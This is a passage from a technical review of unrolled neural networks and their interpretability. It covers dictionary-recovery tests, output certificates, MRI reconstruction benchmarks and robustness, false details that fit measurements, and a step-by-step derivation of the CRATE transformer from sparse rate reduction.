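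Two later papers extend this work. Mehta and colleagues found evidence that their equilibrium networks approximate the proximal step of a penalty that has the symmetries used in training. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) uses learned proximal networks to estimate how uncertain reconstructions are when images differ from the training data.

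### Comparing a learned dictionary with the true one

Parameters are easiest to check in simulations, where the researcher chooses the true values. Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski (2021), in *Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery*, tested whether an unrolled network can recover the dictionary that generated its data. They calculated both matrices in every layer from a single dictionary D, as ISTA does, and trained D. The layers therefore remain steps of the algorithm, but D may still be wrong.

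Their score is the average absolute correlation between learned and true columns, paired one to one to make that average as high as possible. The order and signs of the columns don't count, since changing them only reorders the code's entries or flips their signs. A perfect score is 1, but a dictionary with a serious failure can still score fairly high. In the two-column example, a dictionary that contains (1, 0) twice has lost the second column, yet it scores (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.

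The 50 experiments used random 30-by-50 dictionaries and noisy signals whose codes had about 30% nonzero coefficients. About 40 iterations were enough to recover the dictionary reasonably well, although the loss was still very far from its optimum. The network's parameters could therefore pass a test even when its output would fail one. The dictionary's columns can point in the right directions before the codes are accurate, and a conventional solver can recompute the codes afterwards.

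Below about 50 iterations, unrolling recovered better dictionaries than the standard method, which alternates between computing codes and updating the dictionary. With more iterations it lost this advantage, and each training step took about 1.5 times as long. Training can also become unstable, because errors in the derivatives accumulate while the code uses the wrong columns. In one example, this happened for 40% of the signals. Leaving the early steps out of the differentiation helps, as it does with the curse of unrolling that Mehmood and colleagues analysed.

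Real data has no true dictionary to compare with. Malézieux and colleagues applied a version of the method to six minutes of magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. It found recognizable patterns, including heartbeats, blinks and responses to sounds. With good settings, its patterns had an average correlation of 80% to 90% with 12 patterns from an existing program, and it took about 100 seconds, while the existing program took 1,400. A recognizable heartbeat is good evidence that a learned pattern means something. Agreement between the two programs is weaker evidence, because they rely on the same sparse model. Malézieux and colleagues call evaluating dictionaries an open problem.

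### Changing one named parameter

Another way to test a parameter's role is to change it and check whether the effect has the predicted direction and size. In ISTA, the penalty is L times the threshold. For the signal (2, 0) in the two-column example, raising the threshold by 0.02 should therefore lower the first coefficient of the converged code by 1.6 × 0.02 = 0.032. In the learned layer with Wᵀ = D⁻¹, the same change lowers it by 0.02. The direction is right but the size is wrong, so the threshold no longer has the meaning the written objective gives it.

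One can test an imaging network by replacing the forward operator A, which describes the measurements. If the learned component represents an assumption about images, it should work with other measurements without retraining. Fang and colleagues provide evidence of this kind by training one learned proximal network on CT images, without a forward operator, and applying it to three sets of simulated measurements.

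| Measurements | Learned proximal network | Earlier general-purpose penalty | Penalty trained for these measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT scan with few measurements | 34.14 | 33.48 | 34.76 |
| Compressed sensing, 1/16 | 38.03 | 29.71 | not tested |
| Compressed sensing, 1/4 | 44.05 | 37.94 | not tested |

The learned component worked for all three, and on the CT task it scored only 0.62 decibels below a penalty trained for that task. But the design makes this result likely, because the network could not adapt to particular measurements. In an unrolled network trained end to end, which can adapt in this way, the denoiser might learn to remove the artifacts of one scanner. Image quality would then fall when A changed, even if the new measurements were equally informative. However, Gilton and colleagues point out that training the component separately can require many more images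 to reach the same accuracy.

### Certificates for individual outputs

A network can pass all these tests and still produce a bad image for a particular patient. *Explainable AI via Learning to Optimize* (Heaton and Wu Fung, 2022) proposes attaching certificates to every output. Each certificate measures one property that the designer built into the objective and labels it pass, warning or fail, depending on how the value compares with typical values on the training data.

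In the CT example, the scanner takes 5,490 noisy measurements of an image with 16,384 pixels. The model runs until it converges, minimizing a learned penalty subject to two constraints: pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and the image must agree with the measurements to within a tolerance. Three certificates check the two constraints and the penalty. Since the penalty has no formula, its certificate measures how much the learned proximal step would still change the image. An image fails a check if its value is worse than 95% of the values on the training data. The table shows the results for 2,000 test images.

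| Method | Score (dB) | Fails pixel range | Fails measurements | Fails learned penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | 27.32 | 5.75% | 96.95% | 3.20% |
| Total variation | 28.52 | 0% | 0% | 25.40% |
| Earlier equilibrium network | 30.46 | 47.15% | 0.40% | 5.05% |
| Heaton and Wu Fung's model | 31.73 | 0% | 0% | 5.70% |

The U-Net, an ordinary network that cleans up a rough reconstruction, did best on the learned penalty, so its images usually had plausible texture, but nearly all of them disagreed with the measurements. Total variation produced images that fitted the measurements but often had unnatural flat patches. The two zeros for Heaton and Wu Fung's own model are less informative, because its constraints enforce those properties.

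A certificate can check only what the designer thought to measure. In the earlier two-pixel example, the scanner recorded only the sum, 4, so (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0) would all pass the measurement check. Certificates on outputs also reveal little about how a network works. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a reliable model and a compromised one that have the same accuracy, coverage and calibration in testing. The two differ in a separate check of their explanations and in their accuracy once in use.

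### Whether people benefit

Heaton and Wu Fung present certificates as a debugging aid. A failed certificate often points to the part of the model responsible for that property. If the output is bad but every certificate passes, the designer should look for knowledge that the model lacks. Shlezinger and colleagues likewise argue that the transparency of iterative algorithms lets practitioners reason about convergence and sensitivity to parameters. These are claims about what people can do, but the accompanying experiments measure the methods' accuracy and failure rates.

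A direct test would be to give engineers two equally accurate networks, one unrolled and one ordinary, and ask them to predict which scans each network gets wrong, find a planted fault and correct it without retraining. The engineers might not do better with the unrolled network, because trusting the name of a parameter that has lost its meaning could lead to worse predictions than having no names at all.

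"Interpretable" can mean that the parts of a network do what their names suggest, and the tests above can establish this for a particular trained network. It can also mean that people are better able to understand the network, predict its behavior or repair it, which requires evidence from people using it.

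## Measuring accuracy and failures on imaging tasks

Medical imaging is a good field for testing whether algorithmic structure makes a network less accurate, because engineers know the measurement physics and can run unrolled and ordinary networks on the same scans. When the test scans resemble the training scans, unrolled networks are usually at least as accurate as ordinary ones. But the most accurate unrolled networks keep little of the readable structure that the earliest ones had, and their advantage over ordinary networks can disappear on scans from unfamiliar scanners.

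### Scores on fastMRI

The main public benchmark for accelerated MRI is *fastMRI* (2018), a collection of raw knee and brain scans with 973 knee scans for training. It includes an ordinary U-Net for comparison, trained to remove the ghost copies from the zero-filled image, which is made by substituting zeros for the missing Fourier coefficients. The U-Net uses the physics only once, to produce its input, and never compares its output with the measurements. E2E-VarNet, the unrolled network of Sriram and colleagues, makes that comparison in each of its 12 layers.

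The table shows results on the brain test scans. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and texture in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Network | Parameters | Fourfold acceleration | Eightfold acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-Net | up to 214 million | SSIM 0.945, 38 dB | SSIM 0.915, 35 dB |
| E2E-VarNet | 30 million | SSIM 0.959, 41 dB | SSIM 0.943, 38 dB |

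The unrolled network is clearly better, but unrolling may not account for the whole difference. The U-Net receives a single image that merges the signals from all the coils, so it can't use the differences between them. The fastMRI researchers expected networks with coil information to do better. The U-Net's size was not the main obstacle, since increasing it from 3.35 million to 214 million parameters raised its score only from 36.70 to 37.58 decibels on knee scans accelerated fourfold without fat suppression. Total variation, the classical method, reached 32.6 decibels.

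Accuracy also depends on what the layers contain. Hammernik and colleagues' variational network, whose learned penalties can be plotted, had an SSIM of only 0.813 on knee scans with fourfold undersampling when Sriram and colleagues trained it on fastMRI. With the same kind of sampling, even the smallest fastMRI U-Net scored 0.919 on ordinary knee scans and 0.860 on fat-suppressed ones. Replacing the variational network's filters with U-Nets raised its SSIM to 0.906. On this benchmark, unrolled networks became competitive only after their designers replaced the part that could still be interpreted after training. However, the U-Net version was also about 200 times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its size and how much from giving up interpretable filters.

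Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison in *MosaicMRI*, using scans of the spine and joints. They trained three networks on the same 2,166 scans and tested them on 465 others. At eightfold acceleration, E2E-VarNet scored 38.57 decibels, a U-Net 37.44 and a vision transformer 36.61. The order matches the amount of MRI physics in each network, although the gap between the first two is much smaller than on the fastMRI brain scans.

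### Newer unrolled networks and diffusion

Unrolled networks were still among the most accurate methods in 2025 and 2026. *SDUM* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-layer network for heart scans. A single trained version led the CMRxRecon2025 challenge leaderboard on all four tracks, which covered unfamiliar hospitals, several diseases, a stronger magnet and children. Its lead over the next method ranged from 0.12 to 1.04 decibels. The runner-up on three of the tracks was PromptMR+, which is also unrolled.

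SDUM still alternates between data consistency and learned correction but makes much more of the process trainable. Each layer re-estimates the coil sensitivity maps, and learned weights determine how strongly the data-consistency step corrects each recorded Fourier coefficient. A transformer corrects the image. SDUM can therefore be interpreted as proximal gradient descent only in a generic sense.

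*Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (Mëhillaj and Konukoglu, 2026) describes a network that is closer to the original algorithm than E2E-VarNet is. It uses the same U-Net in all 15 layers, with the layer's number as an extra input, whereas E2E-VarNet has a different U-Net in each layer. The paper also compares the network with K-space Cold Diffusion, a generative method that restores missing Fourier coefficients over 125 steps, and with GLEAM, which trains the layers of an unrolled network separately to match the complete scan. The table gives results in decibels at fourfold and eightfold acceleration on the full fastMRI validation sets.

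| Method | Parameters | Knee, less noisy | Knee, noisier | Brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2E-VarNet | 116 million | 32.41 / 29.90 | 26.83 / 25.79 | 37.42 / 34.38 |
| Shared U-Net, narrow | 8 million | 32.32 / 29.70 | 26.78 / 25.53 | 37.03 / 34.16 |
| Shared U-Net, wide | 73 million | 32.44 / 30.33 | 26.83 / 25.81 | 37.71 / 34.91 |
| K-space Cold Diffusion | 32 million | 31.91 / 29.46 | 27.21 / 25.89 | 32.57 / 29.90 |
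| GLEAM | 116 million | 31.94 / 29.33 | 26.64 / 25.51 | 35.76 / 32.11 |

Sharing the U-Net across layers reduced accuracy only slightly, even with a fourteenth of the parameters, and the wide version matched or beat E2E-VarNet in every case. An E2E-VarNet with just over a billion parameters reached 30.13 decibels on the less noisy knee scans at eightfold acceleration, still below the wide shared network. However, the layer number lets the same U-Net behave differently at each position, so the layers are not identical steps of one algorithm.

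The diffusion method performed best only on the noisier knee scans. Its poor result on brain scans is weaker evidence, because it was designed for a single coil and Mëhillaj and Konukoglu had to adapt it. It took about 2.2 seconds per slice, compared with 0.13 seconds for the narrow unrolled networks.

Chen and colleagues found that scoring intermediate estimates improves the final image, but they still trained all the layers together. GLEAM, which trains them separately, scored 0.2 to 2.3 decibels lower than E2E-VarNet. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu also tried a loss that prescribes a path from the incomplete scan to the complete one, without scoring the final image. Training with this loss reached only 25.50 decibels on the less noisy knee scans at eightfold acceleration. *FLAT* (2025), which proposed this kind of path, also scores the final image. It reports that E2E-VarNet's outputs are unstable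 from layer to layer, and that the *FLAT* training method makes them stable while improving the final image. Training for meaningful intermediate images therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, but it can when the loss leaves out the final image.

### Why structure can help

A network that receives raw measurements and has no built-in physics must learn the forward operator from examples. Chen and colleagues point out that for an image of 256 by 256 pixels and 128 by 128 measurements, this operator is a matrix with more than a billion entries, and that a network that has learned one matrix may fail when the entries change slightly. In MRI, the Fourier transform removes the need to learn most of this operator, even for an ordinary U-Net. The remaining benefit of unrolling comes from repeatedly comparing the reconstruction with the measurements.

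*End-to-end prostate lesion segmentation and detection from undersampled diffusion-weighted MRI* (2026) measured that benefit by removing the data-consistency steps from an unrolled network. A second network then outlined lesions in the reconstructed image, and its score was the overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. At eightfold acceleration, the overlap was 0.222 with data consistency and 0.164 without it. Both values are low, but lesion overlap matters to a doctor, whereas decibel scores average the error over the whole image.

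Structure can also reduce the number of parameters, but it doesn't always. In *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (2025), an unrolled ISTA has 0.20 million parameters, a U-Net has 5.75 million, and an unrolled network that contains a U-Net has 6.98 million. In *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction* (2020), a dictionary-based network performed about as well as the largest fastMRI U-Net on fourfold-accelerated single-coil knee scans, with roughly a tenth of the parameters. Both networks started from the same zero-filled images, so the dictionary-based network needed fewer parameters because of its sparse model rather than extra physics.

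A network with fewer free parameters should need fewer training examples, and some theory supports this. In *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020), Behboodi, Rauhut and Schnoor studied unrolled ISTA networks whose layers all share one learned dictionary. They bounded the gap between the error on training signals and the error on new ones. Under realistic conditions, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of layers, and going from 10 layers to 100 only doubles the logarithm. The growth is this slow because extra layers reuse the same dictionary and add no free parameters.

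The result covers few of the networks in the tables above. E2E-VarNet has a separate U-Net in every layer, so each new layer adds millions of parameters. In a later paper that allows various degrees of parameter sharing between layers, Schnoor, Behboodi and Rauhut found that the number of examples needed grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters and with depth. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that an ordinary network would need more data. They also assume that new signals come from the same source as the training signals, which is often false when a hospital buys a new scanner.

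### Use in hospital scanners

Unrolled networks are already in commercial scanners. In 2020, Pezzotti and colleagues at Philips described Adaptive-CS-Net, which builds on unrolled ISTA. Its layers compare the image with the measurements, transform it into learned features at several scales, soft-threshold those features and transform them back into an image. In the 2019 fastMRI challenge, it ranked first on eightfold-accelerated multi-coil scans and shared first place on fourfold-accelerated ones. Philips says its SmartSpeed software uses this network. Siemens describes its Deep Resolve Boost as a network that also alternates between data consistency and learned regularization.

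Reader studies of such networks test whether doctors reach the same findings from the reconstructed images as from standard ones. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, also from 2020, Recht and colleagues discarded part of the data from 108 patients' knee scans and reconstructed the images with a variational network. Six radiologists then looked for injuries in the standard and accelerated versions. For any feature, replacing one version with the other would have led to conflicting opinions at most 4% of the time, and all six radiologists preferred the quality of the accelerated images. This is good evidence that the images were usable for finding knee injuries, but it is not evidence about interpretability, because the radiologists did not examine the network.

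Regulatory approval does not depend on interpretability either. In the United States, reconstruction software usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. A manufacturer can meet that standard without explaining what the trained layers compute. AIR Recon DL, a GE product based on a conventional convolutional network, received 510(k) clearance, as did its unrolled competitors.

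### Unfamiliar scans

A network's accuracy can fall sharply when the scanner, the body part or the type of image changes. When Arguello and colleagues tested E2E-VarNet on their own scans, it scored 34.76 decibels after training on fastMRI and 38.57 after training on their scans. They also took networks trained on 1.5-tesla scans and tested them on 0.55-tesla scans, all at eightfold acceleration.

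| Network | Familiar scanner | Weaker magnet, 10% of training data | Weaker magnet, all training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2E-VarNet | 38.57 | 28.82 | 29.59 |
| U-Net | 37.44 | 29.09 | 29.58 |
| Vision transformer | 36.61 | 27.84 | 30.17 |

The unrolled network no longer led on scans from the weaker magnet. The transformer, which has the least built-in structure, rose from last place to first with more training data. This test set has only 54 scans of eight patients, but larger experiments had broadly similar results.

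In *UEPS*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained E2E-VarNet on fastMRI brain scans and tested it on ten unfamiliar sets, where its average score fell from 41.93 to 35.33 decibels. They suspected that the learned sensitivity maps were responsible for the drop. To test this, they used the maps to combine coil images with no missing Fourier coefficients, so any remaining error had to come from the maps. The score fell from 44.28 decibels on familiar scans to 38.16 on unfamiliar ones. With maps from conventional software, it fell less, from 44.95 to 41.71.

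They then removed the maps and had the network reconstruct each coil's image separately. This version scored 41.90 on familiar scans, almost the same as before, and 37.54 on unfamiliar ones. It loses information about how the coils relate and takes more computation, but it is still unrolled and has data-consistency steps.

This is one of the clearest examples of algorithmic structure helping researchers repair a network. Because one component had a defined job, the researchers could test it in isolation and then redesign it. Learning the maps had looked like an improvement on fastMRI, where it raised accuracy most when the scanner recorded few central coefficients. Nobody could have seen the failure in those benchmark scores. The algorithmic structure didn't prevent it either, but did help the researchers locate its cause.

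A later paper from the same group, *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), abandons unrolling. It trains a transformer on about a million scans simulated from ordinary photographs. To imitate a real scanner, a program generates random coil sensitivities for each photograph, applies the Fourier transform, adds noise and discards coefficients. The network has no data-consistency step. It removes the ghost copies from each coil's image in a single pass, and a fixed formula combines the results.

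When Shang and colleagues trained E2E-VarNet on the same simulated scans, it did well on familiar data, but the transformer did better on unfamiliar data. Their full system, which also trains on real brain scans, beat the next-best method by 1.06 to 3.95 decibels on every unfamiliar public test set. Its score fell by at most 5.64 decibels between familiar and unfamiliar sets, while the score of an E2E-VarNet trained only on real scans fell by up to 10.01 decibels.

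These results show that an unrolled architecture is not the only way to use known physics, and that with enough varied training examples it may not be the most accurate. They don't show that physics is unnecessary, because the simulation moves it from the architecture into the training data. Accuracy dropped markedly on sampling patterns that the simulation had left out.

Shang and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rate brain scans of 50 people without knowing which method had produced each image. At an effective acceleration of 3.2, every image from the transformer was good enough for diagnosis, while none from E2E-VarNet was good enough or scored above 3 out of 5 for quality. At 5.1, the radiologists rated 100%, 66% and 99% of E2E-VarNet's images of the three types as non-diagnostic, compared with 4%, 0% and 1% of the transformer's.

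The study doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because E2E-VarNet trained only on the fastMRI brain scans, while the transformer also trained on the simulated ones. It is more informative about how to measure failure, because the ratings separated the two methods much more sharply than decibels or SSIM did. A small artifact can look like a lesion even when it hardly changes an average, which is why the ratings differed more.

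Even the transformer, an ordinary network, could be partly inspected after training. Its attention weights show which parts of an image contribute to the correction of a given patch. In one scan, a ghost copy of the front of the skull overlapped the patch at one acceleration, and a copy of the back of the skull overlapped it at another. Attention weights don't reveal the whole calculation, but here the attention moved from the front to the back, as physics predicts.

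### Small disturbances and the dispute over stability

In the influential 2020 paper *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and CT, including Hammernik and colleagues' variational network and another MRI network with data-consistency steps. For each network, they searched for a tiny change to the image that would most damage the reconstruction. Almost invisible changes could produce severe artifacts. Some networks also failed to show small structures added to the images, and some became less accurate when they received more measurements than in training.

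Genzel, Macdonald and März reached a different conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, also from 2020. They searched for the most damaging changes to the measurements and compared the networks with total variation, which has stability guarantees. Standard networks, both unrolled and ordinary, held up well against these changes. One difference was in the training, where Genzel and colleagues recommend adding noise to the measurements. Training on perfect measurements does not penalize a network for being sensitive to small errors in them.

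In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found that carefully chosen disturbances damage the reconstructions of classical sparsity-based methods and of networks that need no training data, as well as those of trained networks. Arguello and colleagues summarize the work as showing that learned and hand-tuned methods lose similar amounts of accuracy when the type of scan changes. Methods with better overall scores also recovered small details better, which is evidence against the concern that networks gain accuracy by smoothing away lesions.

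Some sensitivity to measurement errors is unavoidable with any method. If a detail of brightness 1 changes the measurements by only 0.01, a method that recovers it must multiply that change by 100. A measurement error of the same size and pattern will then appear as a false detail of brightness 1. A method can avoid showing such false details only by leaving out the real ones too.

The three papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Antun and colleagues showed that particular trained networks can fail badly, and the replies showed that networks can avoid such failures and that other methods can have them too. Nothing in the dispute suggests that unrolling alone protects a network. Descent constraints can make layers more resistant to random noise, but these tests used disturbances chosen to do as much harm as possible.

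### False details that fit the measurements

The fastMRI researchers warned in 2018 that a very plausible reconstruction could mislead a radiologist. Two years later, the organizers of the second fastMRI challenge found invented structures in some of the submitted brain images. Arguello and colleagues describe a recent example, a generative model that turns the zero-filled image into a realistic one in up to four steps. At fourfold acceleration, its images looked good but scored only about 33 decibels, compared with 41.62 for E2E-VarNet. Arguello and colleagues attribute the low score to hallucinated details that contradict the measurements, since the model's training did not enforce data consistency.

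An unrolled network's output can also contradict the measurements. E2E-VarNet has no data-consistency step after its last learned correction, so any changes that correction makes to the recorded Fourier coefficients remain in the output. *Prior-Guided Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Fast 4D MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested the network on very fast scans of moving anatomy. On the samples the network had received as input, its output had an error of 3.50, compared with 0.20 for a conventional method and 1.17 for the zero-filled image. Comparing the output with the measurements would reveal this failure, even without the true image.

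The same check can't catch every false detail, as the earlier two-pixel image showed. In a larger image, it can even miss a lesion in the wrong place. Suppose a row of four pixels has true values (5, 1, 1, 1), with a bright lesion in the first pixel, and a twofold accelerated scan records every second Fourier coefficient. The two recorded coefficients are the sum of all the pixels, 8, and the sum with alternating signs, 5 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 4. An image with the lesion in the third pixel, (1, 1, 5, 1), gives the same two values. Melnyk and Neumayer define the null space of the forward operator as the set of images whose measurements are all zero, and the difference between these two images, (−4, 0, 4, 0), belongs to it.

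| Image | Sum | Alternating sum | Fits the scan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth, (5, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | yes |
| Zero-filled image, (3, 1, 3, 1) | 8 | 4 | yes |
| Lesion in the wrong place, (1, 1, 5, 1) | 8 | 4 | yes |

An unrolled network would start from the zero-filled image, which contains two faint copies of the lesion. The learned component has to select the real copy based only on the images it was trained on. If it adds (−2, 0, 2, 0), the lesion moves to the wrong pixel and stays there, even though every layer has performed the function it is named for.

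Using several coils reduces the problem. Suppose one coil detects the first pixel at full strength and the third at half strength, and a second coil does the opposite. The first coil records a combined value of 5.5 if the lesion is in the first pixel and 3.5 if it is in the third, so the measurements distinguish the two images. But if the coils are nearly alike, with strengths of 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.5, the first coil's values are 5.9 and 5.5, and moderate noise can hide the difference. Errors in the sensitivity maps can even make the wrong image fit the data better than the true one.

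Additional measurements can distinguish between possible images when inspecting the network cannot. In the single-coil example, the next Fourier coefficient is 4 if the lesion is in the first pixel and −4 if it is in the third.

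## Deriving a transformer from an objective

Half of an imaging network's objective comes from the physics of the scanner, but no physical law supplies any of the objective for classifying photographs or predicting text. To derive a transformer by unrolling, a designer must first assume what good internal representations look like and express that assumption as a function. If the function describes them poorly, there is no equivalent of a data-consistency step to reveal the error.

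### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. Every layer updates these vectors in two blocks.

The attention block lets tokens exchange information. Each of its heads multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of a token's query with every key, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then outputs the average of the values using these weights. Another matrix combines the heads' outputs, and a skip connection adds the result to the original token.

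The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

### The coding rate and sparse rate reduction

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, posit that each token should lie close to one of several low-dimensional subspaces, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin. The tokens as a whole should still be varied, and each should have few nonzero entries. To measure the first two properties, they use the coding rate

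R(Z) = ½ log det( I + αZZᵀ ), with α = d/(nε²)

Here Z has n columns, one per token, d is the number of entries in each token, and ε is the error allowed in storing the tokens. With logarithms to base 2, R estimates the bits needed per token if the tokens come from a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

Varied tokens take more bits to store, as an example with two tokens of two entries each shows. If ε² is ½, then α is 2. When both tokens are (2, 0), the squared entries add up to 8 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so the determinant is (1 + 2 × 8)(1 + 0) = 17 and the rate is 2.04 bits. When the tokens are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the sums are 4 and 4, so the determinant is 81 and the rate rises to 3.17 bits.

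Sparse rate reduction combines three terms, and higher values are better:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₁

The expansion term, R(Z), rewards variety. The compression term, Rᶜ(Z), is the cost of storing the tokens one subspace at a time:

Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ ½ log det( I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) ), with β = p/(nε²)

Each Uₖ is a matrix whose p columns span one subspace, so UₖᵀZ gives the tokens' coordinates in that subspace. Subtracting this term favours tokens that are compact within each subspace. The last term penalizes the absolute values of the entries of Z, as in sparse coding.

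In the table, the subspaces are the two axes, β is 1 and λ is 0.1.

| Tokens | Expansion | Compression | Sum of absolute values | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 2.04 | 1.58 | 4 | 0.06 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 3.17 | 2.32 | 4 | 0.45 |
| (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41) | 3.17 | 2.32 | 5.66 | 0.28 |

Identical tokens score worst because they have no variety. The last two rows differ only in sparsity. Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together never changes the first two terms, so the objective needs the third to line the subspaces up with the axes.

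### From the compression term to attention

The network that Yu and colleagues derive from this objective is called CRATE, short for coding-rate transformer. Its attention block comes from a gradient step on the compression term, whose gradient is

β Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ)( I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )⁻¹

A step against this gradient shrinks the tokens, most strongly in directions that few tokens use. Suppose the tokens are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The squared entries add up to 8 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. With a step size κ of ½, the step multiplies the first coordinates by 1 − ½/(1 + 8) = 0.94 and the second coordinates by 1 − ½/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The first token becomes (1.89, 0.33), which is closer to the first axis.

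Six approximations lead from the full objective to the attention block that CRATE uses:

1. Each layer treats the terms in turn, first compression and then expansion and sparsity. This discards the guarantee that a step on one part improves the whole.
2. The first two terms of a series, I − M, replace the inverse (I + M)⁻¹, which would be expensive to compute for every head. This discards the higher terms, which are negligible only if M is small. In the example, the exact factor for the first coordinate, 1/9, becomes 1 − 8 = −7, so the step enlarges the coordinate instead of shrinking it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by some of the same researchers, warns that the approximation worsens as the sequence gets longer, even if every token has a fixed length.
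3. A softmax of the similarities (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) replaces the similarities themselves. The aim is for each token to draw mainly on tokens from its own subspace. This discards the sign and overall size of the similarities, since softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1.
4. The token itself replaces the sum of its projections onto all the subspaces. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the whole space, and it discards any overlaps or gaps between them.
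5. The layer adds the attention output to the whole token, although the derivation gives a weighted average, (1 − βκ) times the token plus βκ times the attention output. This discards the shrinkage.
6. A free matrix W replaces βU₁, …, βUₖ, which should carry the heads' outputs back to the full space. Yu and colleagues introduced this change in a longer version of the paper because it made training much faster. It discards the requirement that a head's output return to the subspace it came from.

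The table follows the first token through these changes. Approximation 4 is exact here because the subspaces are the two axes.

| Update | First token | Compression term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 0.5) | 1.88 |
| Exact gradient step | (1.89, 0.33) | 1.66 |
| With the series | (9, 0.38) | 3.85 |
| With softmax, as a weighted average | (2, 0.31) | 1.71 |
| With softmax, added to the token | (4, 0.62) | 2.94 |

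In this example, the softmax largely corrects the problem introduced by the series. The textbook justifies the softmax as a choice of kernel, a function that measures similarity, rather than deriving it from the objective, and other kernels would give other networks. The last row points in the same direction as the one above it but is twice as long, so the compression term ends higher than it started. CRATE also normalizes the tokens, which controls their length, but its attention step alone is not guaranteed to lower the function it was derived from.

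After the third approximation, each head has the form

(UₖᵀZ) softmax( (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )

This is ordinary attention with one matrix, Uₖᵀ, in place of the separate query, key and value matrices. Before the softmax, the score from token A to token B therefore equals the score from B to A, whereas an ordinary head can learn different scores for the two directions. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested making the three matrices equal, and they say that their derivation confirms this mathematically. The derivation explains where a single matrix could come from, since the compression term contains only one basis per subspace, but it doesn't show that separate matrices would work less well.

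### A second route to the softmax

Yu and colleagues also derive an attention-like operation from denoising. They assume that a single token comes from one of several subspaces, with Gaussian noise added. Under some conditions on the noise and the subspaces, the best estimate of the clean token is approximately a weighted sum of the noisy token's projections onto the subspaces. The weights are a softmax of the projections' squared lengths, each divided by twice the noise variance.

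Here the softmax follows from the assumptions, but it compares subspaces, while the softmax in attention compares tokens. For the token (2, 0.5) with a noise variance of ½, the weights are 0.98 for the first axis and 0.02 for the second, giving an estimate of (1.95, 0.01). If CRATE's attention receives this token alone, the only weight in each head is 1, and with β = 1 it returns (2, 0.5) unchanged. Yu and colleagues call the difference minor, but in this example the softmax over subspaces denoises the token and CRATE's attention does not.

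### From the remaining terms to a feed-forward block

The second half of the layer should raise R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₁. The gradient of R also contains an expensive inverse, and two more approximations avoid it:

7. The derivation assumes that the compressed tokens equal DZ, where Z is now the new, sparser representation and D is a square dictionary with nearly perpendicular columns. Multiplying by such a dictionary hardly changes the coding rate, so the expansion term is roughly constant and drops out. This discards any direct push towards variety.
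8. What remains is a sparse-coding problem, and the layer takes one ISTA step towards its solution while allowing no negative entries. This discards the exact minimizer and every negative coefficient.

For each token z, the step is

z ← ReLU( z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ )

where η is the step size and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The compressed token serves both as the signal and as the first guess at its own code. If D is the identity matrix and ηλ is 0.1, the tokens (2, 0.31) and (2, −0.31) become (1.9, 0.21) and (1.9, 0). The second token loses its second coordinate because of its sign, although both coordinates had the same size. Yu and colleagues justify the restriction by interpreting each entry as the extent to which the token uses a column of D, and they cite benefits found mostly in classification.

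In the original paper's appendix, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this step and the objective is heuristic. They then derive a similar step more rigorously, but assume that all the tokens have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Under these assumptions, the expansion term multiplies every token by 1 + 4/(9(1 + α)), an increase of 15% when α is 2. They expect tokens to be spread out in this way at the start of training because the projection matrices are random. The assumption is harder to defend once training has changed those matrices.

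### What training sets

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each parameter affects the training loss, sets the matrices in every layer.

| Learned matrix | What it is meant to represent | What the derivation assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uₖ, one per head | the subspace for one group of tokens | perpendicular columns of length 1, little overlap between heads |
| W, one per layer | the return from the subspaces to the full space | equal to βU₁, …, βUₖ side by side |
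| D, one per layer | the dictionary in which tokens are sparse | nearly perpendicular columns |

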